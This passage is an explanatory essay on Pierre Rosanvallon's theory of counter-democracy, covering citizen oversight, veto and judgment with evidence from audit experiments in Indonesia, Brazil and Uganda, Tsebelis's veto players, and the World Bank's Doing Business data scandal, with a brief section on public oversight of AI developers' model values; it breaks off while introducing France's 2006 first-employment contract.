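# Counter-democracy: citizens' powers of oversight, veto and judgment, and their use on AI developers

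## What is counter-democracy?

Counter-democracy refers to the ways citizens act on their distrust of power between elections. They watch the people who govern, block some of their decisions, and make them answer for what they have done. In *Counter-Democracy* (published in French in 2006 and in English in 2008), the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon treats these habits as a lasting, indirect form of democracy that works alongside elections.

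Rosanvallon was then a professor at the Collège de France and had already written three histories of electoral democracy and its troubles, covering suffrage, representation and popular sovereignty. Scholars knew electoral democracy well. They had also studied protest, resistance to the state and disaffected voters, but mostly separately. Rosanvallon wanted to study these together and describe distrust as a political system with its own history.

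Rosanvallon argues that citizenship has changed its form more than it has declined, and he calls the passive citizen a myth. He began from the familiar complaint that voters in old and new democracies were staying at home and losing confidence in their leaders, even though almost everyone accepted democracy as an ideal. Commentators blamed individualism, a retreat into private life, or elites who had lost touch, and they compared the present with a civic past that Rosanvallon thinks they largely idealised. He argues that no regime has ever been fully democratic, so disappointment has accompanied democracy from the start. The citizens who skipped elections were still striking, marching, signing petitions and joining advocacy groups.

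Later figures support part of this. Turnout has kept falling. *Democracy declined for 8th straight year around the globe, institute finds* (ABC News, 2024) reports that the average share of voting-age people who cast a ballot fell from 65.2% in 2008 to 55.5% in 2023, according to the intergovernmental body International IDEA. The evidence on other political activity is more mixed. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed adults in 33 member countries. Its *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that 23% had signed a petition in the past year, 14% had boycotted a product for political reasons and 9% had joined a demonstration, while 79% said they had voted in the last national election. Many people therefore do something besides vote,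 but voting is by far the most common activity, and one year's averages cannot show whether nonvoters are the ones joining demonstrations. The OECD also found more faith in voting than in petitions or protests: 68% think voting has a moderate or significant influence on what government does, compared with 43% for petitions and 37% for protests.

### Legitimacy and trust

Rosanvallon's explanation depends on the difference between legitimacy and trust, which an election seems to deliver together. Legitimacy is the quality that gives a power the right to rule or decide. A government can be legitimate even when few people trust it, and people may obey a usurper who has no legitimacy. In the introduction to his book (p. 3), Rosanvallon treats legitimacy as purely a matter of legal procedure, so whoever wins the vote is completely legitimate.

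Trust is the expectation that those in power will act honestly and for the common good. Rosanvallon gives it at least three functions. First, it adds a moral and a substantive layer to a procedural right. When a town elects a mayor, the vote establishes the mayor's right to hold office, but not whether the mayor is honest and cares about the whole town. Residents who trust the mayor assume both. Second, trust extends this broader legitimacy into the future, because residents are relying on conduct they have not yet seen. The sociologist Georg Simmel called trust a hypothesis about future behaviour. Third, trust saves effort, since residents who trust the mayor do not ask to see every invoice. Rosanvallon borrows a phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow and calls trust an "invisible institution".

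When people lose trust in a mayor, the mayor keeps the office and the right to it until the next election, but somebody now has to do the checking that trust had made unnecessary.

Rosanvallon later broadened this narrow definition of legitimacy. His next book added kinds of legitimacy that do not come from elections, and by 2024 he counted legitimacy, along with trust and authority, among the invisible institutions, as Urteaga (2025) explains in a review of *Les institutions invisibles*. The narrow definition is still useful for the 2006 argument because it makes the gap easy to see.

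Legitimacy and trust coincide only briefly. The French speak of a "state of grace" just after an election, when the winner enjoys both, and Rosanvallon regards the gap that opens afterwards as the normal condition of democracy. Reformers have tried to close it through electoral changes, such as more frequent votes and forms of direct democracy. Some tried to bind representatives to their constituents' instructions, an arrangement called the imperative mandate. In *Histoire moderne et contemporaine du politique*, his summary of the lecture course behind the book, Rosanvallon (2007) explains that the mandate failed because a parliament cannot hold a real debate if its members may not change their minds after hearing the other side. Citizens who could not dictate decisions in advance turned to pressure from outside. Over time, a tangle of inspections, informal counter-powers and formal checks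 developed. Rosanvallon calls this organised distrust, which uses suspicion to make up for missing trust.

People also distrusted elected governments before those governments had disappointed them. Rosanvallon considers the Agreement of the Free People of England, published in London on 1 May 1649, the first modern democratic manifesto. It set out trial by jury, limited terms of office and civilian control of the army. It also recalled the "woeful experience" of corruption and warned that special interests might seize the new representative government despite every precaution.

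The gap also appears in current opinion. While 68% of people think voting has some influence, only 31% believe that people like them have a say in what government does, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). Trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among those who feel they have a say than among those who do not. Neither question measures legitimacy directly, and the link may run both ways, since people who already trust a government are probably more likely to say that it listens. Still, a large group evidently believes that voting has some influence but feels unheard.

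### Liberal and democratic distrust

Distrust of government is an old theme in political thought, and much of it had little to do with giving citizens more power. Rosanvallon calls this strand liberal. Montesquieu held that anyone with power is likely to abuse it, so a constitution should use one power to check another. James Madison brought this idea to the debates over the American Constitution. On Rosanvallon's reading, Madison wanted a weak government with suspicion built into it, and cared more about protecting individuals from public authority than about making citizens sovereign.

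Benjamin Constant, writing in France after the Revolution, distrusted even rulers whom society had embraced, whereas earlier writers had distrusted those who imposed themselves on it. He noted that in 1793 universal trust had brought respected men into office, and that they then let murderous groups organise. He concluded that a regime founded on the general will can go astray like any other, and that democratic confidence itself needs limits. By 1829 he was writing that every good constitution is an act of distrust. In this tradition the fear of despots came close to a fear of the people, and it often went with doubts about universal suffrage.

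Democratic distrust starts from the opposite worry, that the people have too little control over those they have elected. Its purpose is to hold officials to their promises and keep pressing them to serve the common good. This is the kind Rosanvallon studies, and it differs from liberal distrust more in its purpose than in its tools. A court that strikes down a popular law to protect an unpopular minority is doing what Madison or Constant would have wanted. If residents go to the same court because a minister broke an election promise to clean up their river, they are using it for democratic distrust.

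Democratic distrust has also taken extreme forms. Rosanvallon (2006), in *Democracia y desconfianza*, a lecture he gave in Madrid, quotes the revolutionary Saint-Just's warning that people must fear those who govern. He connects such language in 1793 and 1794 with the dream of abolishing the executive. He sets that dream aside in favour of more ordinary forms of distrust, though he grants that these can also become destructive.

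### Watchdogs, veto-wielders and judges

Rosanvallon sorts the ordinary forms of counter-democracy into three powers. Oversight is the power to watch those who decide, through vigilance, denunciation and evaluation. A local reporter exercises it by reading the council's contracts and printing what the new road really cost. So does an association that tracks which campaign promises a government has kept. In this role the citizen is a watchdog, a word that also covers any person or body that oversees power without holding it.

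Prevention, or veto, is citizens' power to block a decision or get it reversed. Parents use it when they fill the street outside an education ministry until the minister drops a plan to close village schools.

Citizens exercise judgment when they act as judges, making the powerful answer for past acts before a court, a jury or the public. The process ends in a verdict. When a jury convicts a mayor of taking bribes, twelve residents find the facts and attach a penalty to them, which the whole electorate could not do by voting.

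Rosanvallon calls the resulting form of sovereignty indirect because it consists of effects and does not pass through any formal political authority. The reporter cannot cancel the contract, and the parents cannot write the school budget. The jury fits this description least well because it has a formal power, though that power is legal and limited to the case before it. All these people act on a government without being part of it, and they can do so without waiting for an election.

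The prefix in "counter-democracy" can therefore mislead. Rosanvallon means a form of democracy that reinforces the electoral kind like a buttress, not the opposite of democracy (p. 8 of the English edition). A buttress holds a wall up by pushing against it, and the French wording conveys this opposition more strongly. In the course summary, Rosanvallon writes that counter-democracy *contrarie* (thwarts) the other democracy and is also its *contrefort* (buttress). An elected council that expects a reporter to read its contracts has a reason to spend the money as it promised, which makes its election promises more reliable. The pressure can also do damage, which is partly why Rosanvallon chose a slightly alarming word.

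### Why distrust has grown

Rosanvallon traces the growth of distrust to science, the economy and society. On science, he follows the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who described a "risk society" in which people who once associated technology chiefly with progress now associate it with danger. Ordinary citizens cannot assess the dangers without specialists, so they have to rely on the very people they suspect and can at most oblige them to explain themselves. Beck's critics Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe pointed out that this is circular, because a citizen who wants to repair what the specialists failed to foresee depends on the specialists again, and can only go on delegating while looking for better ways to monitor their work.

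The economic cause is more a loss of predictability than hardship. Forecasters have been wrong too often, or have given up on long-range forecasts. The French legislature used to vote on the growth rate it wanted over the next five years, an idea that Rosanvallon says seemed hopelessly outdated thirty years later. Many people also doubt that public policy can do much about the economy.

The social cause is that people have fewer personal ties and trust one another less, and distrust of other people goes together with distrust of governments. In the surveys from around 2000 that Rosanvallon cites, Brazil had the highest political distrust and the lowest trust in other people, with only 2.8% of Brazilians agreeing that most people can be trusted.

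The OECD's 2025 survey is the broadest recent measure of trust. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) reports that on average 40% of people trust their national government, meaning that they chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, while 43% have low or no trust. Trust is low but has not fallen steadily. In the countries with comparable figures for all three rounds, the trusting share was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. Political scientists have disagreed for years over whether trust has fallen across the democracies at all, partly because they were looking at different institutions. In the OECD's results, trust varies widely by institution, with 66% of people trusting the armed forces, 63% the police and 54% the courts, while political parties come last. People therefore have less trust in the bodies that compete for votes, which have the best claim to legitimacy in Rosanvallon's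 narrow sense, than in institutions whose members voters rarely choose.

Brazil now fits the social explanation poorly. Trust in its national government rose by 12 percentage points between early 2022 and 2025, and of the five countries in the survey seeking OECD membership, only Brazil is not well below the OECD average. Ties between neighbours do not mend that quickly, so the cause is probably closer to politics. The OECD's analysis also points to politics, since trust in national government is most closely associated with people's views of how it handles complex questions, such as whether it uses the best available evidence and weighs the interests of future generations. The survey also echoes Beck's worry about technology, with only 42% thinking it likely that their government would regulate new technologies, including AI, appropriately.

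### From governments to AI developers

AI raises the problem of distrust in a setting that Rosanvallon did not have in mind. A small number of private developers choose the values of models that more than a billion people use. Model values are the priorities and limits that a developer trains an AI model to follow, such as how far it should defer to a user who asks for something risky. Some developers publish a model specification, a statement of the values and conduct they intend for their models, and some of them call it a constitution. No electorate voted on these documents, so popular authorship, meaning the public's own free part in deciding model values, is in doubt. Outsiders can still watch developers, try to block what they do and call them to account. But in Rosanvallon's account, these powers buttress an elected government that already has the right to decide. Whether they can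 supply any legitimacy without such a government is a harder question than the one he set out to answer.

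## How do citizens oversee power, and does it change conduct?

Oversight is the least demanding of the three powers. Blocking a project takes a crowd or a court, and convicting a mayor takes a jury, but anyone can read the accounts and tell the neighbours. The forms of oversight, which are vigilance, denunciation and evaluation, all assume that officials behave better when somebody is watching. Economists have tested this assumption on village roads, town halls and clinics. The evidence for it is fairly good where the watchers can get someone punished, and much weaker where they cannot.

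Watching those in power also seemed, at first, to make up for a weakness of representation. During the French Revolution only a few people held executive or legislative office, but everyone could watch them. The Cercle Social, a political club that included the philosopher Condorcet, argued in 1790 that individuals could exercise this part of national sovereignty without representatives. The journalist Brissot ranked watching above voting as a way of influencing legislators. The revolutionaries' word for it, *surveillance*, later suffered from its association with the Terror. Since the 1970s, readers of Michel Foucault have also connected the word with authorities who watch the population. Rosanvallon studies the reverse, a society that watches its authorities, often with similar techniques.

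### Vigilance, patrols and alarms

Vigilance is constant attention to what a government does. In *Vigilance, denunciation, evaluation* (published online in 2010), the first chapter of *Counter-Democracy*, Rosanvallon grants that vigilance produces nothing by itself, since vigilant citizens make no decisions and give no orders. He still counts it as a form of action because it limits what others can do. For example, if officials at a housing ministry know that a tenants' association reads every draft bill, they will probably leave out a clause that would make evictions easier, even if the association never contacts them.

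Rosanvallon borrows a contrast from the philosopher François Jullien to explain how people can act without imposing their will. Jullien argues that Western strategists sought a decisive battle, while Chinese strategists such as Sun Tzu tried to exploit a situation so fully that they could avoid one. Rosanvallon leaves historians to judge whether the contrast is fair, but he keeps the idea of influence without confrontation.

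Strikers and petitioners protest when something has gone badly wrong, but pollsters, expert commissions and reporters now assess every area of policy all the time. Rosanvallon calls this regulatory vigilance. Its clearest effect is on the political agenda. Journalists do little to change people's basic beliefs, but they help decide which subjects politicians have to discuss. Rosanvallon concludes that vigilance is more effective than many official forms of participation. The research on agendas doesn't go that far, because a minister can regularly discuss hospital waiting times without reducing them.

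Whether attention leads to correction depends partly on how it reaches somebody with authority. Rosanvallon borrows a distinction from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz on how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's decisions for violations on their own initiative. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice violations and complain, and they step in when a complaint arrives. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, which would probably work better, and that scholars who saw few patrols were wrong to conclude that it neglected oversight.

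A patrol takes up the overseers' time, much of it on decisions with nothing wrong with them, and misses any problem outside the sample. An alarm takes less of the overseers' time because citizens do the looking, but the citizens have to notice the harm, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble. Tenants will complain about a broken boiler, but they are less likely to discover that the builder used cheap insulation, or to pursue a fraud that cost each of them a few pence. People who are frightened or unorganised may not complain at all.

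Citizens' complaints are also useless unless an institution acts on them. The European Court of Justice's 1963 ruling in *Van Gend en Loos* described the vigilance of individuals protecting their own rights as an effective control on governments. Rosanvallon cites the ruling as evidence that people can exercise vigilance even before they form a single political community, but those individuals had a court willing to hear them.

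### Denunciation and the value of a reputation

Rosanvallon is interested in denunciation in the sense of making something known. The Cordeliers Club, a popular society of the French Revolution, listed among its aims the denunciation of official abuses before "the court of public opinion". More than a century later, American magazine reporters known as muckrakers had a similar faith in publicity. One of them, Lincoln Steffens, filled *The Shame of the Cities* (1904) with the language of sin and salvation. The muckrakers' work also helped shape the programme of the Progressive reformers.

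A scandal can strengthen the rule that was broken. A politician accused of taking bribes will usually condemn bribery, which makes the practice harder to defend. Still, Rosanvallon thinks denunciation mainly affects the reputation of the accused, and he argues that reputation matters more now. When politics was a contest between social systems, one banker's corruption was a minor issue. The Marxist historian Jean Bouvier, writing about the Panama scandal of the late nineteenth century, insisted that regimes fall because of their contradictions and never because of scandal. Parties also vouched for their candidates. As ideologies and parties weakened, voters had to judge whether they could trust a particular person, and they had little besides reputation to go on.

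A politician's reputation helps voters predict conduct they cannot yet see. It is an asset that politicians build slowly and can lose quickly, so a threat to it can influence them long before an election. Jeremy Bentham wrote, "The more strictly we are watched, the better we behave." The eighteenth-century English pamphleteer Junius thought that a free press constantly forced ministers to choose between their duty and their reputation. Junius wrote that this would not work a miracle on a minister's heart but would have some effect on his conduct.

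Public exposure can bring down officials who have broken no law. In February 2005 the French finance minister, Hervé Gaymard, had to resign after the press revealed that his official apartment measured 600 square metres, a perk of office that many people found scandalously lavish. Rosanvallon sees such cases as evidence that social norms themselves have political force, and recalls that the philosopher Pierre Bayle called public denunciation a kind of "civil homicide". But this force works best on people who have a good reputation to lose, so a mayor whose voters already believe he is a thief may have little to fear from proof of it.

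### Evaluation and the sanction behind a rating

Evaluation tests whether officials are competent, using expert and often numerical measurement. It can exist without democracy. Officials in Ming China underwent "great evaluations" every three years, and Rosanvallon describes how censors known as "officials who speak out" used these audits to challenge imperial policy. In modern states, evaluation grew out of auditing public accounts, and specialised agencies have multiplied since about 1970. Citizens also take part, because they know things about a bus route or a school that officials in a distant ministry do not. Rosanvallon compares officials to pupils constantly marked by the people they govern.

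Many of the examiners are independent bodies. Britain set up a Police Complaints Authority in 1984, and France created a commission on the ethics of its security forces in 2000. One French deputy complained that the commission would "consecrate the failure" of the courts, the police, parliament and the government, since none of them would need it if they did their jobs. Rosanvallon answers that institutions always malfunction to some degree, and that the public suspects internal inspectors of protecting their colleagues. An outside body can therefore improve a police force's credibility as well as its conduct. There is a separate dispute over whether such a body may speak for the public.

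Private organisations evaluate governments too. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, regularly publishes ratings of how corrupt countries are. Rosanvallon compares them with the credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. A country with a poor rating may find it harder to borrow from large financial institutions, and in extreme cases, he writes, the effect can be almost as severe as losing an election. Transparency International depends on lenders to impose this penalty, and Rosanvallon gives no figures for how often they do.

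Transparency International's index also measures perceptions of corruption, which can miss a great deal, as Olken (2007) points out in *Monitoring Corruption*. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, people tended to be more suspicious of a road project when its managers had inflated the price of materials. But their suspicions were almost unrelated to how much material or labour was missing, which accounted for nearly all the lost money. The index relies on experts and business people, who may be better informed than villagers but do not physically inspect projects either.

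### Theft under a certain audit

Olken's experiment, which involved digging up roads, covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave each village the money, typically about $8,800, which more than doubled its ordinary annual budget. Each project normally had a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction started that the auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

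Once the roads were finished, Olken's engineers took samples from each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and measured missing money as the gap between that estimate and the amount the village reported. Some material is lost without theft, such as sand that blows off a truck, so the team built four short test roads to measure these losses and allow for them.

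In the villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, although one way of analysing the road data reduced it to 4.8 points, which could have been chance. The improvement came even though people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself, since villages that auditors inspected during construction did not differ significantly from those they inspected only after engineers had measured the finished road.

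Even so, nearly a fifth of the money went missing when officials knew an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of their findings concerned procedure. A missing receipt or an oral tender is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case. They had more reason to fear their neighbours' judgment, and Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

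### Villagers as a fire alarm

Olken also tested what villagers could do by themselves. Project officials had to explain their spending at three public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. In some villages the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, collected the answers in sealed boxes and read out a summary at the meeting. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting.

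They had little effect on theft. Total missing spending fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The comment forms made it somewhat more likely that a meeting would take serious action, such as demanding money back or asking for an outside audit, but only about 3% of all meetings did so.

The invitations reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up about two-thirds of road costs. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this had a personal reason to object at the meeting, whereas the theft of materials took no pay from anyone in particular. Villagers seem to have known more about missing materials than about missing wages, so ignorance was probably not the main obstacle. Village leaders'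 influence was also an obstacle. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, because leaders could otherwise steer the forms towards their supporters.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later working paper on the same experiment, separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. It found that encouraging participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages that expected no audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages that expected one. Villagers who expected an audit may have left the monitoring to the auditors. If so, Olken's average understates what citizens can achieve alone, and patrols such as audits may partly replace citizens' alarms instead of adding to them.

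### Voters and prosecutors in Brazil

Brazil gave auditors' findings a much larger audience than a village meeting. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery, sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one, and posted a summary of the results online. According to one report, a firm with no construction experience billed the town of São Francisco do Conde R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and gave the mayor's family an apartment.

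In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the timing of the lottery to test whether the reports affected how people voted. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in October 2004. The government released 205 of the reports before the election and 168 after it. Because the order was random, the later group shows roughly how voters would have treated similar mayors without the information.

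On average, publishing the audit reports made no significant difference to re-election, but this average combines opposite reactions that depended on what voters already expected. Auditors found corruption in at least 73% of these municipalities, and voters seem to have assumed that there would be some. They punished mayors who turned out to be worse than they expected. When a report listed two violations, publishing it before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. With three violations, the drop was almost 14 points.

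Local radio strengthened the reaction in both directions. In a municipality with one station, two violations lowered a mayor's chances of re-election by 11 points. If auditors found no corruption in a place with local radio, the mayor's chances rose by 17 points. Ferraz and Finan could not randomise which towns had radio or honest mayors, so this evidence is less secure than the comparison of dates, though the results held when they checked for differences in education, income and political competition. They also had no direct record of what voters heard, but they quote a newspaper's account of a challenger in the small town of Viçosa who showed the report on a large screen in the centre and won by 200 votes.

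Audits can make later mayors more honest as well as remove corrupt ones. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could study this effect because the lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice. They compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before, and found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the second group. The number of merely careless or badly documented transactions did not change, which suggests that the first audit had frightened officials more than it had trained them.

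The mayors seem to have been afraid mainly of the law. An audit raised the likelihood of a later police operation or conviction by about 20%, and Avis and colleagues estimate that the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. That estimate depends on the assumptions of a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion, since mayors who could not run again responded at least as clearly as those who could. Across Brazil, courts had convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009.

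Each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption, by 7.5% in places with AM radio and by 10.4% in places with local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media. Mayors did not know how many lotteries the government would hold during their terms, so news of a nearby audit probably made them think they were more likely to be audited themselves.

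Village heads in Java seem to have worried more about the next election than about prison, while in Brazil prosecutors mattered more than elections. Oversight may therefore depend on whichever institution local officials fear. Publishing audits would probably do little in a country where neither voters nor judges punish theft.

### Monitoring clinics without power over them

The best-known experiment on community monitoring found large early effects, even though citizens had no such institution close at hand. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) worked with 50 government clinics in rural Uganda. Local organisations held two rounds of village meetings, where residents learned how their clinic was performing and discussed how to hold its staff to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more closely, staff were absent less often and more people were using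 the services. Björkman and Svensson also reported that deaths among children under five fell by about a third. In a follow-up, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson found that the benefits had lasted four years.

A second team tested whether a few meetings would bring such a large benefit on a larger scale. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, modelled their programme closely on the original and ran it across 376 health centres in 16 districts. The trial took place between 2014 and 2017 and covered 14,609 households, according to Innovations for Poverty Action (2018), a research organisation that helped carry it out. The team also split the programme into parts. Some areas received information and help with planning, some held meetings between residents and clinic staff, and some had both, according to the trial's registration, *Accountability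 Can Transform (ACT) Health* (Parkerson, Posner and Raffler, 2016).

Patients received slightly better treatment and were slightly more satisfied, but people did not use the clinics more and child mortality did not fall. Raffler and colleagues also found no evidence that residents watched or penalised health workers more than before, so citizen pressure cannot easily explain even the small improvement in care. The staff had also seen the information about their performance, and perhaps some responded to it directly.

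In the published version, *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026), Raffler and colleagues doubt that outsiders can do much for development by mobilising pressure from below, at least in conditions like Uganda's. They also stress that people's health at the start differs between countries and changes within a country over time. A programme that saves lives where many children are dying of preventable illness may have less to offer a decade later, which could partly explain why the two trials had different results. The first trial was also small, with only 50 clinics, so chance could have made the benefits look larger than they were. The second result deserves more weight in deciding whether to start a similar programme now.

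Residents could embarrass a nurse who did not turn up for work, but neither programme gave them control over the nurse's salary or job. The comparison with Brazil suggests that better information will not do much if the people who receive it cannot penalise poor conduct. The comparison is not exact, because stealing from a building contract is easier to prosecute than poor care.

### Making consequences credible

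The threat of a penalty can be enough to change officials' conduct. In 2009 Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would choose 30 of them at random for an audit a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig found that the warning alone reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. This form of patrol takes few resources, since the agency influenced 120 municipalities but had to visit only 30.

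Officials who know when audits are due can also behave well for the audit and relax afterwards. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published shortly before an election led to a marked drop in municipal corruption, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues contrast this with Brazil's audit lottery, which mayors could not anticipate.

The information also matters, chiefly because it determines whom people can blame and for what. Avis and colleagues, citing work by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, report that prices for public hospital supplies in Buenos Aires fell by 15% after the government began circulating the prices each hospital paid. The hospitals were buying identical goods, so comparing prices exposed managers who paid too much. A low national score for corruption gives voters no comparable evidence against a particular official.

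Specific information is still not enough to change votes. In a trial with 16,083 people, *Individualized text messages about public services fail to sway voters* tested private messages about services in recipients' own communities during Ugandan local elections. Recipients said they valued the messages, but they did not vote differently. One possible reason is that poor services can have many causes, while a faked invoice is much easier to trace to the person who signed it. Another possible reason is that the texts gave recipients no sign that anyone else was angry, whereas in Brazil the whole town could hear about a faked invoice on the radio.

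### When officials game the measure

People under scrutiny sometimes improve whatever the inspectors check and cheat somewhere else. The auditors in Java checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in other villages. Olken thinks this hiring was probably a substitute for stealing, but allows that an anxious manager might have hired relatives because they were reliable. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues found no support for the explanation that mayors had just learned to hide corruption better after an audit. Shifting the cheating elsewhere therefore reduces the benefit of oversight but doesn't necessarily cancel it.

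Ratings are more open to manipulation than audits because so much can depend on a single number. In 2003 the World Bank began publishing *Doing Business*, an annual report that came to rank about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments advertised a rise in the rankings to investors, and some set up teams to improve their rank. A government could move up by changing the rules that the Bank measured, even if officials didn't apply the new rules to ordinary firms.

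The worst documented failure happened inside the Bank. In August 2020 it suspended the report because of irregularities in the data, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior Bank officials. The changes moved China from 85th place in a draft to 78th in the published ranking. At the time, the Bank's management was asking its member governments, including China's, to support a capital increase. The most prominent official WilmerHale criticised disputed the findings about her role. The Bank was rating countries whose money and goodwill it needed, which shows why a rater's independence matters as much as its method, whether it rates governments or AI developers.

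The Bank abolished *Doing Business* the same month. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024, covering 50 economies. The Bank now publishes the detailed data and the means to reproduce the scores, so outsiders are more likely to spot an unexplained change. It also gives separate scores for the rules, public services and how smoothly the two work in practice, instead of one headline ranking. Some of the evidence comes from surveys of firms, which makes it harder for a government to score well just by rewriting a statute.

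## Why is blocking a decision easier than making one?

Citizens who uncover a bad decision still have to get it changed. Through prevention, they try to stop the decision itself. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu distinguished the faculty to decide, which is the right to give orders or to correct someone else's, from the faculty to prevent, which is the right to nullify what someone else has resolved. He was thinking of branches of government, such as two legislative chambers that can each refuse the other's bills.

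Rosanvallon applies the distinction to citizens. Voters who could not make their representatives follow instructions could still often stop them from taking a particular action. He concludes that popular sovereignty increasingly takes the form of a power to refuse (p. 15).

### Why refusals add up

One advantage of blocking a decision is that everyone can see whether it has worked. A campaign against a bill ends when the bill passes or fails. But campaigners for fairer taxes may win a new law and then spend ten years arguing about whether it made taxes fairer.

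Opponents of a plan only need to agree on rejecting it. Suppose 100 citizens vote on a plan to restrict cars in their town centre. Thirty-five back it and 65 reject it, of whom 25 find it too strict, 20 find it too lax and 20 distrust the mayor who wrote it. The plan loses even though its supporters outnumber each group of opponents. If the opponents had to write their own plan, they would disagree, because some want fewer restrictions and others want more.

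Rosanvallon grants that the voters who elect a government also have mixed motives. But the winners of an election have to govern together, while the opponents of the car plan have nothing more to do together once it is blocked. This makes their coalition easy to assemble, but it may also be easy to split. If the mayor relaxes the plan enough to win over the 25 who found it too strict, it will pass as long as fewer than ten of its original supporters desert it.

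Blocking is also easier because protest gives more weight to people who feel strongly, whereas a ballot counts mild and strong preferences equally. Parents about to lose a village school will march to save it, but taxpayers who would each save a few pence by closing it will stay at home. A determined minority can therefore block a plan that most people mildly favour, so a successful protest doesn't prove that the majority opposed it.

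### How vetoes protect the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave this advantage a formal basis. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the American president and the two houses of Congress. Others are parties whose votes a coalition government needs.

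His main result is that adding a veto player can never enlarge the set of changes that can pass, and will often shrink it. Each veto player accepts only the changes it prefers to the status quo, and a change can pass only if every veto player accepts it. A new veto player can therefore rule out changes the others would have accepted, but cannot bring back a change that one of them has already refused.

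Suppose a town has a speed limit of 50 km/h, its council would like 30 and its mayor would like 40. Each prefers whichever limit is closer to its own ideal. The council will accept any new limit between 10 and 50, and the mayor any between 30 and 50, so only limits between 30 and 50 can pass. Giving a veto to a road safety board that would like 35 doesn't change that range, because the board will accept anything between 20 and 50. Tsebelis calls a veto player like this, whose position lies among those of the others, "absorbed". If the veto goes instead to a drivers' association that wants 60, no change can pass, because the association will accept only limits above 50. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their positions are.

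Removing vetoes can make decisions easier, as happened in the European Union after 1987. Its governments had decided unanimously, which gave each of them a veto. The Single European Act then introduced decisions by qualified majority, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years, according to *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000).

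People who benefit from the status quo have good reason to want more veto players, since an extra one can only help them or make no difference. They need just one veto player on their side, while reformers have to persuade every one. Whether the resulting stability is good depends on the status quo. Tsebelis points out that stability is welcome where a country has established civil rights, but not where a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under apartheid. He also argues that countries with many veto players tend to keep their usual budget deficits, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

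A veto is also a poor tool for people who need something to change. Tsebelis quotes the Roman historian Livy on the tribunes, magistrates who protected the common people, or plebs. The tribunes could forbid other officials' actions, but Livy wrote that the plebs would never have an equal share in government until they could hold executive office themselves.

Rosanvallon extends the idea of a veto to street protests and pressure groups. But a crowd is not a veto player by Tsebelis's definition, because no constitution requires its consent. It can only pressure the people who have the power to decide.

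### The French law that protesters defeated

France had few formal obstacles to new laws in early 2006. President Jacques Chirac came from the same political camp as the majority in parliament, so his veto added no further obstacle. The prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, proposed a first-employment contract (CPE, from its French initials) for workers under 26 in firms with more than 20 employees. It would let employers dismiss them during the first two years without giving a reason. Villepin hoped this would encourage firms to hire young people, whose unemployment rate was 22%, according to DW's *France Drops Controversial Plan to Soften Job Protection*.

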